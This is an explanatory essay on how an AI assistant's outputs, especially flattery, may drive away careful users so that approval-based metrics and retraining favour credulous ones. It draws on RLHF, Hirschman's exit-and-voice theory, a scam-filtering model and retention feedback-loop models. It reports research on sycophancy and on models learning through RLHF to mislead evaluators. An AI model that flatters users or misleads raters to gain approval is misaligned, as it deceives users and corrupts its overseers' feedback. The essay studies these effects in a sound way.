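# How AI outputs can select less critical people to judge them

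## How can an AI system's outputs affect who judges it?

Companies that build AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train and test them partly on human approval. Some of that approval comes from paid raters, and some from ordinary users, who click a thumbs-up or keep coming back. Audience sorting happens when a system's outputs change who uses it, stays with it or rates it. Suppose an assistant's answers put off the people who check them and please the people who don't. The checkers leave or stop rating answers, so the company sees a higher rate of approval even though no one likes the answers more than before.

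Here, a careful user is someone likely to notice errors, flattery or unsupported claims in a given kind of output, and a credulous user is someone likely to accept output with those flaws as good. Both labels depend on the task, so a pharmacist may be careful with an answer about drug doses but credulous with one about contract law.

### How judgements change an assistant

A large language model is first trained to predict which words are likely to follow a given text. At this stage it reproduces the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones, so developers train it further. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, people rank several possible outputs. Second, if more than one person has ranked the same output, the developer combines the rankings, for instance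 by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the rankings to build a reward model, which predicts how much people would like any output, including outputs nobody has seen. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model so that outputs the reward model scores highly become more likely.

A reward model turns many people's preferences into scores. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses one for Meta's chat characters that gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is then σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that about 73 people in 100 will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula includes the prompt, the conversation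 so far and the answer, but not the person who judged it. If different people start supplying the choices, the scores change, and nothing in the model shows that a change of judges was the cause.

In practice, a company combines several such scores. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, among other signals, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

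The human part of the signal has three main sources, of which paid raters are the oldest in RLHF. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular language models. Developers usually buy this data from vendors, who follow detailed written instructions and deliver it in weekly batches. A contract worth about half a million dollars is considered small. The people who supply the judgements, paid or volunteer, make up the rater pool, and somebody has to decide who belongs in it. The decisions Coyne lists include whether to remove raters for giving too many unexpected responses, which is already one way a pool can lose its dissenters.

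The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that users of a deployed assistant choose to give cost far less, as do the side-by-side comparisons that some assistants occasionally show. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) points out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that a company has little control over the quality of their clicks. For example, it cannot slip in a test question with a known answer. The paper models users as more or less attentive, with the least attentive choosing at random. This is a milder problem than credulity. Random choices pull every comparison towards a tie but never reverse it, while a credulous user is biased in the same direction each time, and collecting more clicks does not remove that bias.

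Engagement signals are behaviour that a developer reads as approval, such as returning, continuing a conversation or copying an answer. Meta's pipeline took its main reward from comparisons by trained annotators. It also used two models to predict user behaviour, one for whether a user would give a thumbs-up and the other for whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. After each release, Nie and colleagues collected fresh conversations with the new model and trained the next one on them, through fifteen versions. They had limited trust in the user signals because people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so a model trained to maximise thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. They therefore used the two predictors only to help select training examples, not as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

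Little is known about how other companies balance the three sources. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no openly released model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Where people drop out

A user's opinion reaches the developer only if that person starts using the system, is still using it when the developer measures opinion, and gives a rating or does something the developer treats as one. The system's outputs can influence whether people drop out at each of these points.

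An output's effect on who starts using a system is the hardest to observe, because people who never sign up leave no record. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content appeals to readers with extreme views and alienates moderate ones. An assistant known for flattery could plausibly attract some new users and put off others in the same way. Research data often also leave out people who quit early. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of a coding assistant inside Google and sampled only people who had made more than ten requests, to exclude trivial tests. This filter is sensible, but it also excludes any programmer who tried the tool five times, found it unsatisfactory and gave up.

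Retention is the share of users who continue to use a system from one period to the next. Nam and colleagues scored the sentiment of what 372 developers typed to the assistant over four weeks, then checked who used it again in the following four. Developers who had sounded more negative were slightly less likely to return (a correlation of 0.15, which the researchers call low). This is evidence that unhappy users leave, but not that careful users do, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a user can be frustrated by a correct answer and satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

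Some metrics by definition exclude people who have left. Meta's measure of engagement "depth" is the average amount of activity among users who were active. If five users send 20 messages a week and five send 2, depth is 11. If the five light users quit, depth rises to 20, even though nobody is sending more messages. Meta reports depth alongside "breadth", which averages over everyone in the test group, active or not, and would fall in this example.

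The rating step removes the most data. In the Google logs, users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, likewise put the usual share of interactions with explicit feedback below a few percent. They assume, however, that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, and cite a deployed system whose ratings implied 34% quality where a corrected estimate gave 83%. Selective rating can therefore make a system look much worse than it is. It can make a system look better than it is only if dissatisfied users rate less often than satisfied ones, which requires separate evidence.

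### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has two styles of output, A and B. Style A is approved by 60% of careful users and 60% of credulous users. Style B is smoother and less accurate, and 30% of careful users and 80% of credulous users approve of it. When the developer gives B to 500 careful and 500 credulous users, 150 + 400 = 550 of them approve. That is 55%, which is lower than A's 60%.

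The developer leaves B running anyway. Each month 80% of the careful users and 95% of the credulous users stay, and no new users join. Everyone who stays keeps their opinion, and within each group, those who approve are as likely to leave as those who don't.

| Month | Careful users | Credulous users | Total | Users who approve of B | Approval of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
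| 1 | 400 | 475 | 875 | 500 | 57% |
| 2 | 320 | 451 | 771 | 457 | 59% |
| 3 | 256 | 429 | 685 | 420 | 61% |
| 6 | 131 | 368 | 499 | 333 | 67% |

During the third month, B appears to overtake A. By month six it leads by seven points, although half the users have left and the number of people who approve of B has dropped from 550 to 333. Nobody has changed their mind, and B's average approval has risen only because the group being counted has changed, which is called a composition effect. Approval of B equals 80% minus half the careful users' share of the audience, so B overtakes A once that share falls below 40%.

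A new comparison would not reveal the mistake. If the developer ran another randomised test of A against B on the 685 people left in month three, A would score 60% and B 61%. That result would be accurate for those 685 people but wrong for the thousand the developer started with. If the developer then trained the assistant on the new ratings, the training would push it further towards B.

After three months, about 76% of the 550 people who initially approved of B remain, compared with about 59% of the 450 who disapproved. Statisticians call the lost opinions "missing not at random" because the chance of recording an opinion depends on the opinion itself. If the developer knew which users were careful, it could count the two groups separately and see that approval had not changed in either, but usage logs don't record which users are careful.

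The effect can occur even if nobody leaves. If all 1,000 people stay but careful users rate half as often as credulous ones, measured approval of B is 63% from the first day. If careful users instead rate twice as often, which is closer to what Morandi and Viswanathan assume about dissatisfied users, measured approval is 47%.

Newcomers weaken the effect but don't remove it. If equal numbers of careful and credulous people join every month and the retention rates hold, the audience settles at one careful user for every four credulous ones, and approval of B settles at 70%. The whole example depends on the gap in retention between the two groups, which is an assumption here.

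### Sorting, sycophancy and deception

An AI system can also gain approval without improving if the same people come to judge it more favourably. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, works by winning that user over. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, who either read replies to an interpersonal dilemma or discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive either flattering replies or replies that did not take their side. Those who received flattering replies rated them as better, trusted the system more and were more inclined to use it again. Because assignment was random, a difference in audience cannot explain the result. The effects also held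 after the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, which is evidence against the idea that flattery works only on a gullible minority.

Cheng and colleagues found that flattered participants said, on average, that they were more likely to return, so flattery should help an AI system retain people who enjoy it. But they didn't track who had left a month later, and the average could have risen even if flattery strongly put off a few participants.

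Deception of raters is a different effect, in which a person tries to judge correctly but fails because the output has become better at looking right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 on programming problems. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim. The original study still describes clearly what deception of raters would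 look like, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces it.

In principle, one could tell sorting from the other two by asking the same people again. Their approval would rise if the assistant had become more flattering or misleading, but stay the same if only the audience had changed. Real cases may well be mixed, since a flattering answer can win over one reader and drive away another who sees through it.

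### Why the model needs no intent

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They distinguish covariate shift, a change in who the users are, from concept shift, a change in what a given user likes. Audience sorting is a covariate shift, and they note that a recommendation system can register this kind of self-selection as better performance.

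They also distinguish between incentives that exist and incentives that a learning algorithm can learn to act on. A recommender has an incentive to drive people away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. By the same logic, an assistant trained on approval has this incentive whenever some users are easier to please. An algorithm that never observes how its actions change its audience cannot learn to act on the incentive, though it can still drive people away by accident.

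In their simulated news service, each type of user has a "loyalty", the tendency to use the service, which rises or falls with that type's interest in the article at the top of the page. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically shrunk to a single type. The researchers designed loyalty to respond this way, so the result is not evidence of how often real services lose users like this. They wanted to test an extra layer of training that repeatedly copies the best-performing versions of the recommender, and the user base changed faster with that layer.

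In the worked example, style B doesn't change and no algorithm learns anything. B's approval still rises by twelve points in six months because B puts off one group of people more than the other.

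## Do careful users leave or fall silent first?

In the example of the two styles, careful users left four times as fast as credulous ones, and B rose only because of that gap. Economists have had reasons to expect such a gap since 1970, and a model from computer security shows how someone could profit from it. Experiments with AI assistants provide much less clear evidence for the gap. On average, participants liked being agreed with, largely regardless of their personality or their opinion of AI, and hardly any experiments recorded who stopped using the assistant.

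### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked how a firm or public service learns that its quality is falling. Customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain and press for improvement, which he called voice. Most economists expected lost sales to alert managers. Hirschman pointed out that exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and whose complaints would be most useful, are often the first to leave.

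A drop in quality drives away different customers than a price increase does. Suppose two people subscribe to a research service that costs $20 a month. The first cares a great deal about accuracy and would pay up to $50. The second rarely notices mistakes and would pay up to $25. If the price rises to $30, the second cancels and the first stays. If the price stays the same but the service becomes careless, it might be worth $15 to the first and $24 to the second, so the first cancels. A company used to losing its least committed customers over price would not expect to lose the first subscriber.

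Hirschman got the idea from the Nigerian railway. Lorries competed with it even for peanuts grown some 800 miles from the ports, a distance over which trains should have had the advantage. Despite this competition, the railway performed badly for years. Hirschman thought this was because the angriest shippers had switched to lorries instead of making trouble for the railway's managers. The managers worried much less about the lost revenue, because the state covered the railway's deficits.

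In his argument about schools, the people who care most about quality leave first only if they can reach something better. When state-run schools get worse, the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones, and the state schools lose the parents who would have fought the decline. But when one of the best private schools gets worse, such parents have nowhere better to go, so they stay longer and fight.

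Users of AI assistants can switch easily, since several companies offer one for free, but they may not find one that flatters them less. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that on average they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases. Those models are now old, but if the assistants on offer all flatter to a similar degree, a careful user, like the private-school parent, has no better option to switch to. They can put up with the flattery, complain or stop using assistants.

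In Hirschman's account, loyalty can delay the exit of the most demanding customers. Loyal customers stay longer than the quality alone would justify, and they have a reason to complain because they hope the product will improve. Loyalty only has to keep them until somebody has listened, and their complaints carry weight because they might still leave.

People also stay for reasons other than loyalty, as Hirschman acknowledged. A programmer whose employer pays for only one coding assistant will probably keep using it, but may see no point in rating its answers. If the assistant's developer learns from ratings, it will then miss that programmer's opinion just as if they had left.

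In a later essay, Hirschman also took back part of his account of complaint. He had treated complaining as a chore that people try to avoid, but the American protests of 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, reminded him that people can find it deeply fulfilling. This fits users who campaign publicly against a chatbot's flattery, but it is less likely to explain who clicks thumbs-down on a faulty spreadsheet formula.

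### Why a scammer wants sceptics to go away

Hirschman's railway was worse off without its critics, but *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) describes scammers who are better off without skeptical recipients. Emails that promise a share of stolen millions often name Nigeria, although the country is widely associated with this kind of fraud. Herley found that 51% of the emails on a website that collects them mentioned Nigeria, and another 34% mentioned some other West African country. Scammers already invent details such as a dead general and a secret deposit box, so they could surely name a different country.

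In Herley's account, sending the first email takes almost no work, but every reply leads to a long and laborious correspondence. If someone replies, becomes suspicious after two weeks and backs out, the scammer has done that work and received no money. The scammer therefore wants replies only from people who will go all the way to sending money.

Suppose there are *N* people, and a fraction *d* of them would pay. Each payer brings a net gain *G*, and each correspondence with a non-payer costs *C*. The scammer ends up corresponding with a fraction *tp* of the payers (the true positives) and a fraction *fp* of everyone else (the false positives). The expected profit is then

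(*d* · *tp* · *G* − (1 − *d*) · *fp* · *C*) · *N*.

If the scammer corresponds with everyone, both fractions equal 1, and the scheme makes money only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in a hundred pays, for example, each payer must bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

Otherwise the scammer has to be selective, and any change that brings in more payers also brings in more time-wasters. Profit is highest when the next few payers would only just cover the cost of the time-wasters who come with them. In Herley's notation, this is where *tp* rises (1 − *d*)/*d* · *C*/*G* times as fast as *fp*. As payers become rarer, this ratio rises and the scammer has to be more selective.

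Herley works through an example in which a payer brings in nine times the cost of a failure. The percentages below are his, and the profits come from his formula, assuming a failure costs $1.

| People who would pay | Selection | Payers pursued | Non-payers pursued | Profit per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Loose | 81.8% | 18.2% | $572 |
| 1% | Loose | 81.8% | 18.2% | −$107 |
| 1% | Strict | 34.0% | 1.3% | $18 |

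When payers become ten times rarer, the loose selection that used to be best loses money. The strict selection still makes a small profit, but it misses two-thirds of the people who would have paid. The number of victims falls 24-fold, even though potential victims are only ten times rarer.

Scammers can't see who is gullible, so they use an absurd letter to select those people. Anyone who has heard of the scam, looks it up or asks a sensible relative doesn't reply. Herley suggests that perhaps one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for it, so the letter has to put off nearly everybody. A more believable letter would probably attract more replies and more victims, but it would make less money.

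This explanation is elegant, but Herley had no data on which letters succeed. A critical post, Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, suggests instead that beginners with little money copy a cheap, familiar format and mostly fail, while a few better letters that don't mention Nigeria may earn more. If so, the absurdity isn't a filter, though Herley's arithmetic would still be right about what a filter is worth to someone who loses out by pursuing false positives.

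A sceptical user can lower an AI assistant's score when its developer scores it on approval. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as +1 and a thumbs-down as −1. A user who approves 30% of the time, like the careful users of style B, lowers the total by 0.4 per rating on average, while a user who approves 80% of the time raises it by 0.6. The assistant therefore scores higher if the careful user never rates anything. The break-even approval rate is 50%, which follows from Herley's condition for pursuing everyone if the chance of approval replaces *d* and *G* equals *C*.

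But the comparison with scams fails on both motive and money. On Herley's account, the scammer picks whatever wording filters best, whereas an assistant's manner could drive off critics without anyone having chosen it for that purpose. A sceptic is also worth nothing to a scammer, but a sceptical subscriber pays the same monthly fee as an admiring one and costs about as much to serve. A company that sells subscriptions therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep both. The incentive to lose critics comes only from scores in which their disapproval counts against the assistant, and it competes with the company's wish to have more customers.

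### Who is drawn to flattery?

The idea that flattery sorts an audience is most convincing if some people like flattery and others can't stand it. Cheng and colleagues ran the largest test of whether people like it. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from posts whose authors a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people had a live chat of eight rounds about a conflict of their own.

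Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the dilemma experiment and the live chat, trust was 6 to 9% higher, and willingness to return with similar questions was 13% higher. In the live chat, willingness to return rose by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. The effects are moderate, but each followed a single exchange.

The researchers also looked for moderators, traits that make an effect stronger or weaker. None of the traits they tested significantly changed how much flattery raised ratings of quality, trust or willingness to return. If the increase came only from a credulous subgroup, one would expect traits such as enthusiasm for AI, agreeableness or inexperience to predict a larger effect. Gender, agreeableness and experience with AI were associated with some of these ratings, but not with how much flattery raised them. The one exception was that,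 in one of the dilemma experiments, flattery did more to convince people with a more positive attitude to AI that they had been in the right.

In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that the same reply came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less and thought its advice was worse, but its flattery shifted their view of the dispute just as much, so being sceptical of AI in general did not protect them.

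This is good evidence against the idea that people divide simply into gullible ones who enjoy flattery and sensible ones who don't, but weaker evidence that no such division exists for a particular task. Personality and attitudes to AI are poor measures of carefulness, which depends on what someone knows about the question. Nobody can look up whether they were right to miss a friend's wedding, so even people who usually check answers have little to check. Detecting a difference between two groups' reactions also takes many more participants than detecting an average reaction, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

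Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so some of the effect they found may come from people disliking being told off. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of the same model, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked to choose which to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering version. Those people tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice.

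There was a clear favourite, but almost half the participants wanted something else. This split could occur if everyone had roughly the same taste and the choice was close. It could equally occur if 85% of credulous people and 24% of careful people chose flattery, with equal numbers in each group. Only in the second case would people sort themselves by how careful they are, as the worked example requires.

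Ibrahim and colleagues tested some traits in a separate three-week experiment. The 1,364 participants discussed personal problems with one of the three versions or, in a control group, with none. Compared with the neutral version, the flattering one moved people 0.37 points on a seven-point scale towards preferring the AI to friends and family for advice. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. The effect was no stronger in people who already trusted AI advice, were more agreeable or had weaker social networks.

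Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that accuracy can put people off. They tested four versions of one model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter heavily, and an ordinary one with no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the heavy flatterer 9%. When 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they rated the accuracy-first one lower than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

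The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. Either way, if people who give low ratings tend to leave, an assistant like this would lose the people who most want agreement, and its remaining users would be more critical on average.

The ordinary model in this experiment already agreed with users' stated opinions about 72% of the time on one of the benchmarks. Heavier flattery did not significantly raise its ratings for respect, satisfaction or trust. People may already have had all the agreement they wanted, or some may have liked the extra flattery while others disliked it, leaving the average almost unchanged. The second possibility matters for sorting, but we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

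### Who notices?

People can leave because of a flaw only if they notice it or its consequences. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an assistant, which argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the condition. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

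Without an outside check, people in these experiments did not learn to distrust an assistant that had misled them in every conversation, so they would have had no reason to leave it. A programmer whose code crashes gets such a check within seconds, but someone who asks for a summary of a book they haven't read may never get one. Careful users will therefore probably leave over errors mainly in tasks where errors come to light.

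In one of the few results on individual differences, the same experiments found that participants with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, were best able to resist persuasion. But the assistants argued for right answers as well as wrong ones, so participants who resisted were not always catching mistakes. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it generally repels people.

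Other research, by Waggoner and Kennedy, links need for cognition to more trust in algorithms. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, cites this work, and its starting hypothesis was that the trait makes doctors rely more on an AI system. Both findings could be true, since someone who enjoys thinking a problem through might follow good advice more readily and bad advice less. But we can't assume that thoughtful people are the ones who leave.

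Expertise looks like a better candidate, though the evidence comes mostly from people who lack it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. They mostly didn't notice the sycophancy and blamed themselves for its effects. One participant thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it contradicted their mistaken theory about the problem. A novice like this may well leave the better assistant.

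*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) is a study of online comments in which people describe how they caught ChatGPT flattering them. Some had grown suspicious of openings such as "Perfect" and "Fantastic". Others pretended to be a different person and asked again, or put the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Comparing assistants shows users both the flaw and a possible replacement, and Hirschman would expect them to leave in that situation. But the comments come only from people who noticed the flattery, so they can't show how common such people are. They also can't show whether those people left.

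People also notice only part of what researchers call sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked people to read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, excitement, and obsequiousness, which covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please. Readers who saw more obsequiousness tended to have a lower opinion of the chatbot, and those who saw more excitement tended to have a higher one. Uncritical agreement was not clearly linked to a higher or lower opinion.

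Readers who already dislike a chatbot are probably quicker to see its compliments as grovelling, which may partly explain the link between obsequiousness and a low opinion. These people were also reading someone else's conversation, and flattery is probably easier to spot when it is aimed at another person. Still, the pattern suggests that gushing praise would drive away more people than quiet agreement with a mistake, although the mistake can do more harm.

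### Who leaves?

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether users leave. About 16% of the people assigned to an AI did not finish all 12 sessions, and the researchers found no significant difference in drop-out between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. This is mild evidence against flattery driving large numbers of people away. However, the study paid participants for each part and gave them a $10 bonus for completing every session, so they had a reason to keep using a chatbot they disliked. Equal drop-out can also hide differences in who left. If the flattering version had lost 50 sceptics and the challenging version had lost 50 people who wanted comfort, the totals would match but the remaining users would be quite different.

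A small difference in retention would be enough. In the example of the two styles, if careful users had a monthly retention of 93%, two percentage points below that of credulous users, instead of 80%, style B would still overtake A in the twentieth month. A three-week experiment with a few hundred people in each group would be very unlikely to detect a gap that small.

Theorists sometimes assume that the users who leave differ from those who stay. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) describes an assistant that gradually adapts its replies to whatever seems likely to keep a person talking, and writes that some users leave while those who remain continue the loop. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and has no data on who leaves. The logs of Google's coding assistant record who left, but they don't show which users were careful.

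There is even less evidence on whether careful users who stay fall silent. Dissatisfied users may rate more often than satisfied ones, although careful users and dissatisfied users are not always the same people. The experiments with assistants can't settle the question because the researchers asked every participant for an opinion, including any who would never click a thumbs-down at home.

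## When does losing some users become a self-reinforcing loop?

In the example of the two styles, the assistant stayed the same while its audience changed. In practice, developers keep retraining their assistants, partly on judgements from the users who remain. If careful users leave slightly faster than credulous ones, the next version will suit credulous users slightly better, which may drive away more of the careful ones. Researchers have worked out when such a loop keeps growing and when it fades. Almost all of this work is theory and simulation, and much of it concerns simpler systems than chatbots.

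### Retraining on the people who remain

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) set out the basic model in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. One of their examples is a speech recogniser that makes more mistakes with a minority accent. People with that accent stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of their recordings and makes even more mistakes with their accent.

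The model divides users into groups. In each round, every group experiences an average loss, which is higher the worse the outputs suit it. The number of users in group *k* in the next round is

λₖ(*t* + 1) = λₖ(*t*) · ν(*R*ₖ) + *b*ₖ.

Here λₖ(*t*) is the current number of users in the group, *R*ₖ is the group's loss and *b*ₖ is the number of newcomers. The retention function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. The developer then refits the system to minimise the average loss of everyone present, so a group that has shrunk has less weight in that average.

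A fixed point is a state of the audience in which each group gains exactly as many people as it loses. It is stable if the audience returns to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Only a stable fixed point is likely to last, because chance will always push the numbers slightly off balance.

### A fair compromise that doesn't last

In the simplest example from Hashimoto and colleagues, one group wants the answer −1 and the other wants +1. The loss is the squared distance between the system's answer and the one a person wants, and the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss). The answer with the lowest average loss is the average of what the users want. With two equal groups, that average is 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and about 37% of each group stays. If equal numbers then join each group, the groups remain equal and the best answer remains 0, so this is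 a fixed point.

If 100 people join each group in every round, each group has about 158 users at the fixed point. The table shows the equations' results when the groups start at 166 and 150 users instead.

| Round | Users who want +1 | Users who want −1 | Answer | Share of +1 group who stay | Share of −1 group who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 166 | 150 | 0.05 | 41% | 33% |
| 10 | 183 | 140 | 0.13 | 47% | 28% |
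| 20 | 244 | 123 | 0.33 | 64% | 17% |
| 30 | 465 | 109 | 0.62 | 87% | 7% |

At first the imbalance grows by about 10% per round. If one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below, the answer moves by 0.01 and the larger group's loss falls by 0.02. This raises its retention by about 2%. Together with its 1% larger size, that means about 3% more members stay than when the groups are balanced. Those who stay make up 37% of the group, so its lead grows from 1% to about 1.1%.

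A developer could easily miss the loop in its early rounds. The smaller group, which wants −1, still makes up 43% of the audience after ten rounds, but 19% after thirty. Eventually the answer gets close to +1, and only about 2% of the people who want −1 stay for another round. That group never quite disappears, because 100 new people keep trying the system, but nearly all of them leave immediately.

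Hashimoto and colleagues also give a general test. When *K* groups have equal sizes and equal losses, the fixed point is unstable if

*S* > (1 − ν) / (−ν′/*K*),

where ν′ is the slope of the retention function and *S* measures how strongly the groups' losses respond to a change in the mix. In the example, the slopes of the two losses are 2 and −2. Their squares add up to 8, and dividing by the curvature of the average loss, which is 2, gives *S* = 4. The right-hand side is 0.63/(0.37/2), or about 3.4. Since 4 is greater than 3.4, the compromise is unstable.

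The outcome is worse if the loss is the plain distance instead of its square. The best answer is then the median, which jumps to +1 as soon as the group at +1 is larger by one person. No retention function can make the compromise stable. Something similar could happen when a developer settles disagreements between raters by majority vote, since a 51% majority has the same effect as a 99% majority.

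The loop can also start by chance. In another simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a simple classifier sorts cases from two groups, and users leave in proportion to its errors. A thousand people join each group per round. One classifier setting works well for both groups, but the best setting for either group is little better than a coin toss for the other. Random fluctuations eventually give one group a small lead, and in most runs accuracy for the other group collapses after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, the training data contain almost nobody from the losing group.

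The researchers also had online workers retype tweets in African-American or Standard American English, using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two, and asked whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then put the answers from 1,000 of these tasks into their equations. Retention in the African-American English group was about 70% with ordinary training and 85% with distributionally robust optimisation, a method that guards against high losses in any sizeable group. However, the workers only said whether they would come back, and the researchers simulated the rounds that followed.

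### Which group wins?

For an assistant, −1 could stand for a blunt, carefully checked style that careful users want, and +1 for a smooth, agreeable style that credulous users want. The table then shows an assistant losing its careful users. The model is symmetric, so if the careful group had started with 166 people and the credulous group with 150, the assistant would have become blunter every round and the credulous users would have left.

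In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) proved that, under certain assumptions, whichever group the first version of a model retains better gains share in every later round. They assume that the audience is growing and starts with the same mix as its newcomers, and that when a group's share rises, retraining raises its retention and lowers the other group's. An assistant's initial slant could therefore determine whether its share of credulous or careful users grows, even if both groups sign up in equal numbers.

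If groups *a* and *b* have newcomers β and their retention rates settle at π, the audience settles at the ratio

(β*ₐ*/β*_b*) · (1 − π*_b*)/(1 − π*ₐ*).

If equal numbers of careful and credulous users join, and 80% of the careful users and 95% of the credulous ones stay, as in the example of the two styles, this gives one careful user for every four credulous ones (0.05/0.20), the same ratio as before. Retraining makes the ratio more extreme because the gap between the retention rates widens as the mix of users changes.

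The loop could favour credulous users for several reasons. They may be easier to please, since an assistant can flatter them on any question but can satisfy careful users only by answering correctly. Suppose the assistant's ordinary mistakes add 0.5 to careful users' loss whatever its style. Even at the compromise, 22% of careful users would then stay, compared with 37% of credulous ones. Careful users may also leave more readily over a given flaw, as Hirschman expected of demanding customers.

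A difference in how often users rate answers would have the same effect. If the developer retrains on ratings and careful users rate half as often as credulous users, two equal groups produce an answer of 0.33 instead of 0. The assistant then starts at the point it reaches in the table after twenty rounds, with 64% of credulous users and 17% of careful users staying. If careful users rate twice as often instead, the answer is −0.33 and credulous users leave faster.

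### What stops the loop?

Newcomers keep both groups from disappearing, but more newcomers do not by themselves make the compromise stable. If twice as many people join each group, both groups double in size and the test above gives the same result.

Turnover unrelated to the outputs helps. If one in ten of the people who would otherwise have stayed leave anyway, perhaps because they changed jobs, a small imbalance shrinks by about 1% per round instead of growing by 10%, and the compromise becomes stable. But the same equations have two other stable points, where one group outnumbers the other by about four to one, so ordinary turnover can protect a balanced audience without rebalancing one that is already lopsided.

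High retention slows the loop but doesn't stop it. Even if users care so little about the difference that 95% of them stay at the compromise, a small imbalance still grows by nearly 5% per round. Everyone who leaves does so because of the outputs, so the imbalance keeps growing in the same direction.

In the model in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2023), people who have left have a small probability of coming back in each round. In their simulation, ordinary refitting still drove most of the minority group away. They kept both groups by planning several rounds ahead, which meant accepting a classifier that slightly favoured the minority.

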